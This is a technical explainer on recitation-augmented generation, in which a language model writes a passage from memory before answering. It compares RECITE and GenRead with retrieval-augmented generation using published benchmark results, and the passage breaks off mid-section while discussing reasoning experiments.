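# Recitation-augmented generation: using a language model's memorised text in place of retrieval

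## What does it mean to recite instead of retrieve?

Recitation-augmented generation is a method for getting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer factual questions. The model first writes a relevant passage from memory, as if reproducing a text from its training, and then answers from that passage. In the more familiar method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents in an external collection and gives them to the model before it answers. RAG therefore uses text that somebody wrote and that anyone with access to the collection can look up, whereas the model generates a recited passage itself, and that passage may or may not match anything ever written.

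### Where a model's text comes from

A language model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of writing, the training data, and adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may rate "cat" as more probable than "chair" or "moon". To produce longer text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and has the model predict again. The starting text, usually a question and some instructions, is called the prompt.

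The probability of a whole passage is then a product of many small predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Recitation relies on this. After writing a paragraph about Beethoven's last years, a model assigns different probabilities to possible answers than it would after seeing only the question.

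To pick a token, the software can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), which in principle gives the same output every time. It can also draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), so "Harry" is sometimes followed by "Potter" and sometimes by "Truman". A sampled recitation can therefore differ from one run to the next, even though the weights have not changed.

Sometimes the randomness hardly matters, because one continuation has nearly all the probability. When Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3.1 70B the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", greedy decoding continued with verbatim text from the first Harry Potter book. This is an example of memorisation, which means that training has stored a specific text in the weights so that information about it can be recovered from the model. Extraction means getting such text out, verbatim or near-verbatim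 (with only small differences, within a stated limit), and showing that it matches the original. Lemley and Cooper stress that even a model's developers typically do not know which pieces of information it retains, or where, so researchers mostly have to generate text with the model and compare it with the original.

### Closed books, open books and recited ones

A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) contrasts this with contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt.

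*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of a model's weights as a store of facts. It turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. On 305 questions with one-word answers, the largest version of BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, had the right word among its ten best guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base built with a purpose-trained extraction system. For some relations, rewording the gap sentence improved the same model's results, and Petroni and colleagues concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the models knew. This was an early hint of the problem recitation tries to solve, which is that a question can fail to bring out a fact that is in the weights.

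A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used real questions instead of sentences with gaps. They called the task closed-book question answering because the model has to answer from memory, like a student in a closed-book exam, whereas an open-book system may look things up. They trained Google's T5 models to answer with no document supplied, and scored them by exact match, the share of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the like. On questions that people had typed into Google, the score rose from 25.9% for a model with 220 million weights to 32.6% for one with 11 billion. The drawbacks they report are that the model gives no indication of where an answer came from and that it "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Hallucination usually means a false statement or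 an invented text presented as fact.

RAG, also from 2020, is the open-book reply. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever scores the chunks against the question and hands over the best few, and a generator reads each of them alongside the question and writes the answer. Search, then read. In symbols, summing over the chunks that the search returns:

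p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

On the same kind of Google questions, the retrieval system of Lewis and colleagues reached 44.5%, against 36.6% for the best closed-book T5 in the comparison. A model given retrieved text can still answer from its weights. When none of the retrieved chunks contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right. But Augenstein also points to studies in which models ignore a supplied document that conflicts with what they learned in training.

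In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed making the model write its own passage, a method they named RECITE. They explained it with a student in a closed-book exam who is asked for the tenth decimal of pi. The student has almost certainly never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of pi is 5", but has read the number itself, probably many times. So the student writes down 3.14159 26535, counts to the tenth place and answers 5.

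The analogy highlights that a language model is trained to predict running text, which exam questions rarely resemble. Reciting a passage is much closer to that training task, and the model can then take the answer from the passage. In terms of the formula above, recitation keeps the form of RAG but changes the source of p(passage | question). RAG gets it from a search over a fixed collection, whereas recitation gets it from the same model that then answers the question. A gap or bias in the model's weights can therefore spoil both the passage and the answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, because every intermediate step comes from the model, the method may reinforce biases that a trustworthy outside collection could have corrected.

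### Recalling, reciting, reasoning, regurgitating

The pi question is also useful for pulling apart four behaviours that people often run together. Suppose a model gets the question and answers correctly. The output might look like any of these:

- It writes "5" and stops. That is recalling a fact.
- It writes "The first ten decimals of pi are 3.14159 26535, so the tenth is 5." That is reciting a passage, admittedly a short one, and answering from it.
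- It works out pi from a formula, say 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), carries enough terms to fix ten decimals, and reads off the last. That is reasoning step by step, and it would succeed even if the digits of pi had never appeared in the training data.
- It writes "5" and then carries on with three paragraphs from somebody's web page about the history of pi, word for word, with no mention of the page. That is regurgitation: memorised training text where nobody wanted it, or where nothing marks it as a copy.

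In real outputs, the hardest distinction to draw is between reciting and reasoning. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or working text, before the final answer. Simple factual questions usually require no working out, but the model may use the trace to recite related facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It was reciting like the student with the digits of pi, although nobody had told it to. The researchers then extracted the facts from the trace, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly again.

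Broader measurements support the example of the king. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), separated facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly from facts it had not stored. Thinking before answering let models optimised for thinking produce 40–65% of the stored facts, but at most about a fifth of the others. We would expect a smaller gap if the models were mostly deducing answers from other knowledge. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), conclude that the right reasoning for recall "is whatever elicits the memory", and that it need not be a deduction or even make sense to a human reader.

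A recitation is presented as the reproduction of a text, which is why it raises problems with sources. A list of kings in the model's own words is not quite a recitation, because it isn't presented that way.

Reciting differs from regurgitating in the request and the labelling, though the words can be identical. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses "regurgitation" for any exact or near-exact copy that a model generates, whatever the user intended, and "extraction" for cases where the user was trying to get the copy. The narrower sense of regurgitation, text that is unwanted or unmarked, is more useful for discussing recitation, because a recitation is by definition something the prompt asked for.

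Language models also copy text without being asked to. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave the leading chatbots of the time ordinary writing tasks, such as a tutorial or a travel post. On average, 8–15% of the text belonged to strings of 50 characters or more that also appeared word for word on the web. Strings that short include many stock phrases, but for people writing on matched tasks, the median share was zero. The chatbots' training data is secret, so the study used a web snapshot as a stand-in. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, instead used three models whose full training data is public. Prompting with everyday sentences produced far less training text than a deliberate attack that prompted with the opening lines of a training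 document. But with no prompt, or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much as under the attack, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and training collection. Most of the reproduced text was licences, code and templates, which appear thousands of times in training data.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* showed GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles. OpenAI called such prompting misuse and said it was making its systems more resistant to it. Yet recitation prompts are meant to elicit much the same behaviour, with the aim of improving accuracy.

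### Two claims in one word

To say that a model "recites" is to claim both that writing out the text helps it answer better and that the text copies a passage that already existed. Both claims are true in the pi example because the digits of pi have only one correct version and appear in many books, so any string that helps the model is bound to have been printed somewhere. For most other questions, either claim can be true without the other.

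Text can help a model answer correctly without being a copy of a source. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace of Gemini 2.5 Flash with filler that contained no facts, the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler. A single copy of the sentence helped less than the repeated version.

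More troubling, a recited passage can look like a source and still be wrong. Sun and colleagues print one that was recited for a trivia question about which physicist gave his name to the principle that momentum and position cannot both be precisely determined. In the passage, Heisenberg publishes the principle in 1935 with assistants named Walther Gerlach and "Walther von Braun". The principle dates from 1927, Gerlach was not Heisenberg's assistant, and the other name looks like a garbled version of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. The passage is far too unreliable to be an encyclopaedia entry, but it works as an intermediate step because it contains the answer, "Heisenberg".

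Conversely, text from a good source can be useless for a question or lead to a wrong answer. For questions that need two passages, Sun and colleagues wrote four worked examples by hand, using web searches, to show the model how to recite. One asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The passage supplied is accurate, but it describes *Arthur*, a different periodical founded in 2002, while *First for Women* dates from 1989. Anyone answering from the passages would wrongly choose *First for Women*. The listed answer, *Arthur's Magazine*, is correct because that magazine began in 1844, which the passages never mention. According to the passages in another example, a man named Miller married a Japanese-born singer, but the listed answer for his wife's nationality is "American".

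Sun and colleagues counted how often the recited passage and the final answer did not match, for two of their models on trivia questions. In about 12% of attempts, the final answer was correct although the passage did not contain it. In roughly 8–10%, the passage contained the correct answer but the model gave a wrong one. These figures are loose evidence on whether the recited text helps, because the count looks for the words of the answer in the passage, and the model might have answered correctly without any passage. They also don't measure whether the model copied the passage, so the Heisenberg passage would count as a success.

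Checking for a copy means searching for the passage in actual documents, but even an exact match doesn't prove that the model memorised it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) points out that a model can perfectly reproduce a sequence that never appeared in its training data. If the text follows a template with only one sensible continuation, such as a chapter index or a run of increasing numbers, the model can rebuild it from the pattern. Similarly, a model could calculate the digits of pi or recall them, and the output would be the same. A match therefore shows that the wording exists somewhere, but attribution, which means identifying the document that a passage came from or that supports it, takes further evidence.

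## How does a model recite a passage and answer from it?

RECITE relies mostly on prompting an ordinary language model with a few examples of recited passages. The model writes a passage for the new question, then answers with that passage in its context. Sun and colleagues repeated this 20 times per question and took the most common answer. Only one variant involves further training.

### One question, twenty passages

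The first prompt contains worked examples, usually five, followed by the new question. Each example gives a question, then a statement that the answer "can be found in the following Wikipedia page, section, and paragraph", then a passage. In one trivia example, the question is which symphony was Beethoven's last, and the passage is a sentence about 1823, the year he finished the Missa solemnis, the Ninth Symphony and the Diabelli Variations. The model continues this pattern without any change to its weights, so after the new question it writes text that looks like a paragraph of Wikipedia.

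The examples took very little human work to prepare. For Natural Questions, whose questions were typed into Google by users, annotators had already marked the paragraph or table that answers each question, and Sun and colleagues reused a few of those. For TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts, they put together passages for five training questions by hand.

The procedure does not check whether a recited passage exists anywhere. Sun and colleagues rely on what they call "fuzzy memorization", where the prompt need not match any training text, and they judge the passages by the resulting answers.

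The software writes a passage by sampling each token from a short list of the most probable ones (top-k sampling), so passages can differ a lot from one run to the next. Asked when daylight saving time started in the US, Google's UL2 model produced four passages. One was about Britain in 1916, two described the practice in general terms without a date, and only the last answered the question, giving 1918 for the United States.

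A second prompt then turns each passage into an answer. It starts with the recited passage, followed by ordinary pairs of questions and short answers, and ends with the new question. This time the software decodes greedily, because the variety should come from the passages. Each passage and its answer form one path, and the final answer is the one that most paths produce.

The vote comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where it served to combine several lines of reasoning about the same problem. If aᵢ is the answer from path i, the winner is the answer a with the largest count:

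argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 when the path gives answer a and 0 otherwise. Weighting each path by its probability gave very similar accuracy, so a plain count is enough. Voting over recitations can help because a fact often appears in several documents. For example, the Wikipedia page for London Bridge or the page for March 1973 could say that Queen Elizabeth II opened the new bridge on 17 March 1973. Different passages can therefore lead to the same correct answer, while the wrong answers will, with luck, differ from each other.

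The vote counts only the answer from each passage. Asked whether two bands are both from the United States, UL2 placed each band in a different city in each of four recitations. All the cities are American, so all four recitations support a "yes".

### Questions that need two passages

A recitation normally covers one article, which is too little to answer a question such as where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. For such questions, each worked example contains two numbered passages. The model writes both passages in a single output, so the second can use a name from the first.

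In one path for the film question, the first passage named the director as Adriana Trigiani, and the second, about Trigiani, mentioned a home in Greenwich Village, the correct answer. Another path reached the same answer in the same way. In a third, neither passage mentioned where Trigiani lives, and the model gave the useless answer "New York City". Greenwich Village would win a vote among these three paths by two to one. Direct prompting, where the model answers from the question alone, also produced "New York City".

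### What RECITE scored in 2022

Sun and colleagues tested four models: Google's PaLM (62 billion weights) and UL2 (20 billion), Meta's OPT (30 billion), and Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code as well as text. All four are long out of date, so the results don't indicate how current systems perform. HotpotQA, the third set of questions, is the only one that requires combining documents. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA, they used only the first 1,024 questions to reduce computing costs.

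| Questions | Method | PaLM-62B | UL2-20B | OPT-30B | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Direct | 25.76 | 10.16 | 14.97 | 31.45 |
| | Recitation, 20 paths | 28.70 | 14.16 | 17.84 | 35.84 |
| TriviaQA | Direct | 65.38 | 48.73 | 45.90 | 81.84 |
| | Recitation, 20 paths | 65.84 | 53.42 | 49.02 | 83.50 |
| HotpotQA | Direct | 20.51 | 16.99 | 16.70 | 28.32 |
| | Reasoning steps, 20 paths | 23.73 | 17.68 | 16.89 | 34.38 |
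| | Recitation, 20 paths | 26.46 | 19.04 | 17.77 | 37.11 |

*Exact match, in per cent, with four or five worked examples in the prompt.*

Recitation beat direct prompting in all twelve comparisons. The gain was three to four points on Natural Questions, but PaLM gained less than half a point on TriviaQA, and OPT's gain on HotpotQA was 11 questions out of 1,024.

The weaker models gained more from recitation on TriviaQA. Sun and colleagues suspect that trivia questions already contain a lot of context, so a strong model has less to gain from reciting. That may be right, but when they tested several sizes of another model, FLAN-T5, on the same questions, the largest gained the most.

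Giving PaLM more worked examples produced a similar improvement with less computation. With 64 examples instead of five, it reached 28.98% on Natural Questions by answering directly, slightly more than recitation achieved with five. Recitation with 64 examples reached 31.34%, so the gains from the two methods partly add up.

### Passage hints

If the software samples only the most probable tokens, the 20 recitations come out much alike and the vote adds little. If it samples more widely, the passages vary more, but so do their facts, and the model tends to repeat a wrong fact in its answer. The fine-tuned version of RECITE is meant to avoid this trade-off by randomising the choice of passage but not its wording.

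The model samples several passage hints, which are addresses within Wikipedia made up of the page title, section headings and paragraph number, such as "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". Software removes duplicate hints, and the model writes the passage for each remaining hint by greedy decoding. It then reads the passages together as a single context before answering.

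A few examples in the prompt were not enough to teach this. Many models had Wikipedia's text in their training data, but usually without the section titles, so they had little chance to learn which address belongs to which paragraph. The researchers therefore trained PaLM further. They sampled passages from the Wikipedia pages that Google ranked highest for users' queries, and used a model to write a question for each passage. PaLM then learned to take the question and produce the hint, followed by the passage. The training took 10,000 steps, or about a day on 64 of Google's specialised chips.

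With hints, PaLM's exact match on Natural Questions rose to 32.20%, from 28.70% with plain recitation and 25.76% with direct prompting. The hints may not account for the whole improvement, because the extra training also gave PaLM another day of training on the kind of page that Natural Questions takes its answers from. Sun and colleagues report no run with the same extra training and no hints, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

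### Recited, retrieved and correct passages

To test how good the recited passages are as reading material, the researchers kept the questions and the model fixed and changed only what the model read before answering. In place of a recited passage, the model read either the top result from BM25 or the paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer. BM25 is a classic search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

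| What the model reads first | UL2-20B | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 10.16 | 31.45 |
| Recited passages, 20 paths | 14.16 | 35.84 |
| Top BM25 passage | 16.31 | 33.20 |
| Correct passage | 41.02 | 49.32 |

*Exact match on Natural Questions, in per cent.*

Giving UL2 the correct passage raised its score by almost 31 points. Recitation achieved 4 points, or about 13% of that gain, and BM25 achieved about 20%. For Codex the order reverses, with recitation achieving about a quarter of the possible gain and BM25 a tenth. A stronger model may have more useful text to recite, which would explain the reversal, but two models are too few to show a trend. The comparison also somewhat favours recitation, which had 20 attempts while BM25 supplied one passage.

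Both models missed most of the possible gain. Either the recitations lacked the necessary facts or the models failed to use them, and the researchers examined the individual paths to see which.

### When the passage contains the answer

For 1,024 trivia questions, Sun and colleagues sorted every path by whether the passage contained an accepted answer and whether the model's final answer was right. These are the shares for UL2:

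| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | 33.60% | 7.87% |
| Passage does not contain it | 12.10% | 46.44% |

The recited passage contained the answer in 41.47% of paths, and in those the model answered correctly 81% of the time (33.60 out of 41.47). In the remaining paths it was correct 21% of the time (12.10 out of 58.54). For OPT, the figures were 75% and 21%.

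A passage that contains the answer is associated with a fourfold higher success rate, but the table can't show whether the passage causes the success, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model's answers didn't depend at all on what it had recited. For an easy question, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, Shakespeare's name would appear in both the passage and the answer. For an obscure question, the passage would lack the correct answer and the model would answer incorrectly. Its table would show much the same gap, even though the passages had no effect on the answers.

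To test whether a passage affects the answer, researchers can change the passage and keep the question the same. UL2's score quadrupled when it was given the correct paragraph, so supplied text can change what a model answers. But people, not the model, had picked that paragraph. The kings of Nepal experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is a closer test because it gave the model facts that the model had produced itself. A direct test of RECITE would be to swap the key fact in a recited passage and see whether the answer changes with it.

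Spelling differences can also cause sorting errors. In the Beethoven example from the prompt, the passage has "the Ninth Symphony" while the answer is "9th". Whether such a path counts as containing the answer depends on which spellings are accepted.

A second breakdown, by question, shows more clearly where the method fails. UL2 got 53.42% of the questions right by majority vote. For another 19.82%, the correct answer was the final answer in at least one of the 20 paths but lost the vote. For 5.66%, it appeared in a recitation but never as a final answer, and for the remaining 21.09%, it did not appear at all.

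Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. UL2's pass@20 here was about 73%, roughly 20 points above its accuracy with the vote. A better way of choosing among the answers could therefore have improved accuracy far more than recitation did. Other ways of letting a model write before it answers can also raise pass@k. Gekhman and colleagues found substantial gains from reasoning even when they allowed many attempts per question.

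### How much of the gain comes from voting?

In the headline comparison, direct prompting gave one answer per question, while the recitation answer was chosen by a vote among 20. Voting over repeated attempts can help even without recitation, so some of the gain may come from the vote.

In the error table, the paths with a right answer add up to 33.60 + 12.10 = 45.70%, which is UL2's average success rate for a single path. Direct prompting got 48.73% on the same questions, so UL2 did about three points worse with one sampled recitation and no vote. OPT also did about three points worse, with 42.63% against 45.90% for direct prompting.

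To test whether more recitations help, the researchers sampled 20 per question and recomputed the vote on random subsets of different sizes. Accuracy on TriviaQA tended to rise as the subsets grew. They also ran UL2 with five different sets of worked examples. Direct prompting averaged 48.42%, five recitations 49.75%, and 20 recitations 52.68%. Results varied by only 0.5 to 0.7 points between sets, so the choice of examples doesn't explain the rise from five recitations to 20, which accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

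On trivia questions, these two models gained only with the vote. The recitations may still have helped, since a vote over direct answers might have achieved less, but the RECITE paper doesn't include that control.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran it on newer models. They took three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three sets of factual questions, sampled 32 direct answers to each question, and kept the most common one. This brought "only marginal gains" over a single answer. Their explanation is that a vote can't rescue a correct answer that the model gives less often than some wrong one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before a single answer helped more, though not consistently. (Further training that rewarded correct answers helped far more than either, and raised Llama-3.1-8B from 30.15% to 46.39% on Natural Questions.)

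If UL2 and OPT behaved like the newer models, the recitations contributed to RECITE's gains, which voting alone would not have produced. That assumption is quite uncertain, because the newer models had been instruction-trained, saw no worked examples, and had their answers graded by another language model instead of an exact-match rule.

HotpotQA allows a fairer comparison within the original study, because the researchers also tested chain-of-thought prompting there, in which the worked examples show reasoning steps instead of passages. Like recitation, it used 20 paths and a vote. PaLM scored 20.51% with direct prompting, 23.73% with chain-of-thought and a vote, and 26.46% with recitation and a vote. Chain-of-thought therefore achieved more than half of PaLM's gain over direct prompting, and over two thirds of Codex's, without reciting any passages. Recitation still scored higher for all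 four models, by between 0.9 and 2.7 points, and the vote can't explain that difference.

It did so even with poorer examples. The reasoning prompt gave the correct founding year of *Arthur's Magazine*, while the recitation prompt had a passage about the wrong periodical. But OPT's 0.9-point lead is nine questions, so the advantage is slight for the weaker models.

### GenRead and the background document

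Around the same time, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) developed nearly the same method, GenRead, in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*. They started from retrieval-augmented generation and replaced the search engine with a language model. The model writes a "background document" for the question, then the same model or a smaller one reads the document and answers.

They describe it with a sum of the same form as the one for retrieval-augmented generation, for a question q, a document d and an answer a:

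p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) × p(d | q)

Here, though, d can be any document the model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. There are too many such documents to sum over, so GenRead, in its simplest form, replaces the sum with a single document, meant to be the most probable one. In practice, the model writes this document by greedy decoding and then answers from it.

RECITE can be read as another approximation to the same sum. It draws 20 passages at random, so a kind of passage that the model writes a tenth of the time gets about two of the 20 votes. Using the single document takes much less computation, but the answer then depends on that document being a good one.

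For a perfectly consistent model, the sum in the formula would equal the probability that the model gives to the answer directly, so writing a document first would on average change nothing. Any real gain therefore means that the model's direct answers don't reflect everything it would write down if asked.

GenRead did produce a gain without a vote. It used OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT with 175 billion weights, and the prompts contained no worked examples. With one document, exact match rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA, and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions, a set of questions suggested by Google's autocomplete. The same step raised InstructGPT's accuracy in judging whether factual claims were true from 77.6% to 80.4% on one collection and from 59.4% to 65.5% on another.

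This partly fills the gap in the RECITE results. A single greedy document from a large, instruction-trained model helped, although a single sampled recitation from UL2 or OPT did not. However, InstructGPT's prompt for reading a document included an instruction to reply with "just one entity", which suits exact-match scoring, and its prompt for direct answers did not. This difference can hardly explain the whole improvement, because InstructGPT scored only 19.7% on Natural Questions when it read BM25's top passage under the same instructions, slightly less than with no passage.

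Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with up to 3 billion weights, on thousands of example questions to answer after reading ten documents at once. InstructGPT wrote the documents, which needed to differ from one another, but sampling didn't vary them enough. For the question of what type of music Mozart composed, nine of the ten sampled documents included "chamber music", and none contained any of the other accepted answers as listed.

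Their remedy was to vary the examples in the prompt:

1. InstructGPT writes one document for every question in the training set.
2. GPT-3 converts each pair of question and document into a list of 12,288 numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts the pairs into ten clusters of similar ones.
3. For each new question, InstructGPT writes ten documents. Each time, it sees five example pairs from a different cluster.

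The clustered prompts raised the share of Natural Questions for which at least one of the ten documents contained an accepted answer from 66.2% to 70.9%. They also raised final-answer scores by about two points on average over plain sampling. Variety seems to matter more than the clusters, because scores were only about one point lower when the researchers drew the example pairs from the whole training set regardless of cluster.

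With clustered prompts and the larger reader, GenRead scored 71.6% on TriviaQA and 54.4% on WebQuestions. The same reader with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages scored 66.3% and 50.8%. On Natural Questions, retrieval did better, with 50.1% to GenRead's 45.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions whose answers change over time. Asked who has the most followers on Instagram, for example, GenRead answered "Cristiano Ronaldo", which was marked wrong because the listed answer, "Selena Gomez", was years old. Passages from a Google search did no better than GenRead on Natural Questions, at 45.0%. Giving the reader both generated and retrieved documents worked better than giving it either alone.

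These results depended heavily on the model that wrote the documents. Of four sizes of InstructGPT, only the largest beat retrieval. Documents from OPT gave 62.1% on TriviaQA, well below retrieval, and documents from Codex gave 72.6%. Yu and colleagues estimate that writing ten documents takes about 3,000 times as much computation as looking them up in an existing index, although building the index also takes a large amount of computation once.

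The researchers then checked 100 of GenRead's answers to Natural Questions by hand. Exact match counted 49 as correct. Another 29 were marked wrong only because the list of accepted answers was outdated or incomplete. For example, "Geoffrey Palmer" was marked wrong because the list had only "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". That left 22 real mistakes. In 12 of them, none of the documents contained the answer, mostly because InstructGPT had generated false information. In the other 10, the answer was there but the reader missed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the exact-match scores for all these methods are too low, and that errors occur both in writing the passage and in reading it.

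Sun and colleagues describe RECITE's passages as recited from the model's memory, whereas Yu and colleagues refer to GenRead's passages throughout as generated documents. Yu and colleagues never claim that a document copies anything, and they test only whether it contains the answer or leads to it.

Some prompts ask the model to generate a document, while others ask it to retrieve one. Thirty computer science students wrote candidate prompts, and the best one in a trial on 200 questions was "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question." Half of the top ten mention Wikipedia. The two that told the model to "retrieve" a document ranked last among the ten. On the full Natural Questions test, the model answered 40.7% of questions correctly with "Retrieve a Wikipedia article to address the posed question" and 45.9% with the best prompt.

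A model prompted for a Wikipedia passage can write text that is not in Wikipedia. One test question asks for "the collection of the districts to the east of the Jordan River", and the accepted answers are Jordan and the Golan Heights. Several of InstructGPT's documents repeat the question's clumsy phrase almost word for word, then identify the districts as the West Bank, which is on the other side of the river. All ten sampled documents were counted as containing a correct answer because they included the word "Jordan".

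## Why does recalling text first help a model answer?

Reciting a passage first can improve a model's answer, which is odd because the passage contains nothing that wasn't already in the model's weights. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which lead to different predictions.

Sun and colleagues suggest that recalling text helps because a passage looks more like training data than a bare answer does. If this resemblance explains the benefit, text should help more the closer its wording is to the training data.

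Reciting text may also help by giving the model more computation before it answers, because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If this explains the benefit, meaningless filler should help about as much as a recited passage of the same length.

The last explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier for the model to produce. If so, true facts, however they are worded, should improve accuracy more than filler of the same length, and false facts should reduce accuracy.

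All three could be true at once, and most of the evidence bears on how much each contributes.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Recitation can help only if the answer, or something that leads to it, is in the model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in the training data of every model in the study.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. The article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, stopped just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In one test the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question placed after the text. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right in either test.

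To test recall, the researchers removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in conversational wording. The other two gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. A model had to pass all four to count as recalling the fact. They tested 13 models and collected eight responses to each question from every model.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking first, and still failed to recall 11–12% with thinking.

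Scoring accounts for some of this gap, because a fact counts as stored if it passes one of two tests but counts as recalled only if it passes all four. Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. But the gap also depends on how well known the fact is, which scoring doesn't account for. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Thinking helped more with the obscure facts, raising recall by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for the popular ones.

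These results give mixed support to the familiarity explanation. As it predicts, the opening of the article brought out facts that a bare question did not. But the opening also contains related facts, such as the names of the other band members, so we can't tell whether its wording or its content helped. None of the 104 comparisons between questions that followed Wikipedia closely and conversational versions showed a significant effect of wording after correction for the number of tests. If familiar wording does help, it seems to take more than a phrase or two.

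The researchers also considered two less interesting reasons why thinking might help. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck, or the model might work the answer out from other facts. For example, it could guess where Oasis played their first show by reasoning that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands.

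Variety can't explain the results for models trained to think, because thinking made them give the right answer more consistently. The possibility that the models worked out the answers is harder to rule out, but thinking recovered far fewer of the facts a model had not stored than of those it had, and the questions didn't require multi-step deduction.

The Gemma 3 models had no such training, only a prompt to reason step by step, and they behaved differently. With the prompt, they more often gave at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less often gave the right answer reliably. RECITE shows a similar pattern. For UL2 and OPT, one sampled recitation did worse than a direct answer, but a vote among 20 did better. So prompting an older model to recite may have worked partly by producing a wider range of answers to vote on. The Gemma 3 study can't separate the effect of training from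 other differences between the model families, such as size.

A model can also recall stored facts without writing text first. Yang and colleagues improved a model's recall by training it further without letting it write any reasoning.

### Reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues looked for the cause more directly. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference in results comes from how the model uses them.

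The questions came from two sets of 1,000 each. SimpleQA-Verified has realistic questions, 903 of which need only one fact. EntityQuestions has questions built from templates, of which the researchers kept four kinds: who wrote a work, who someone is married to, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely, which matters when a model gets many attempts.

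Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode, and the researchers compared the results by pass@k. If c of n samples are correct, the chance of at least one correct answer among k of them is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose that 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three samples, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. With k = 1 the formula gives 0.2, the ordinary accuracy.

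Giving a model many attempts at a question (a high k) shows whether it can reach the correct answer at all. A correct answer that comes up once in a hundred attempts barely affects single-attempt accuracy, but it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. So reasoning made likely answers more likely and also produced correct answers that the model almost never gave without it.

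To summarise each comparison in one number, the researchers averaged the relative gains over all values of k up to 100, giving larger k more weight:

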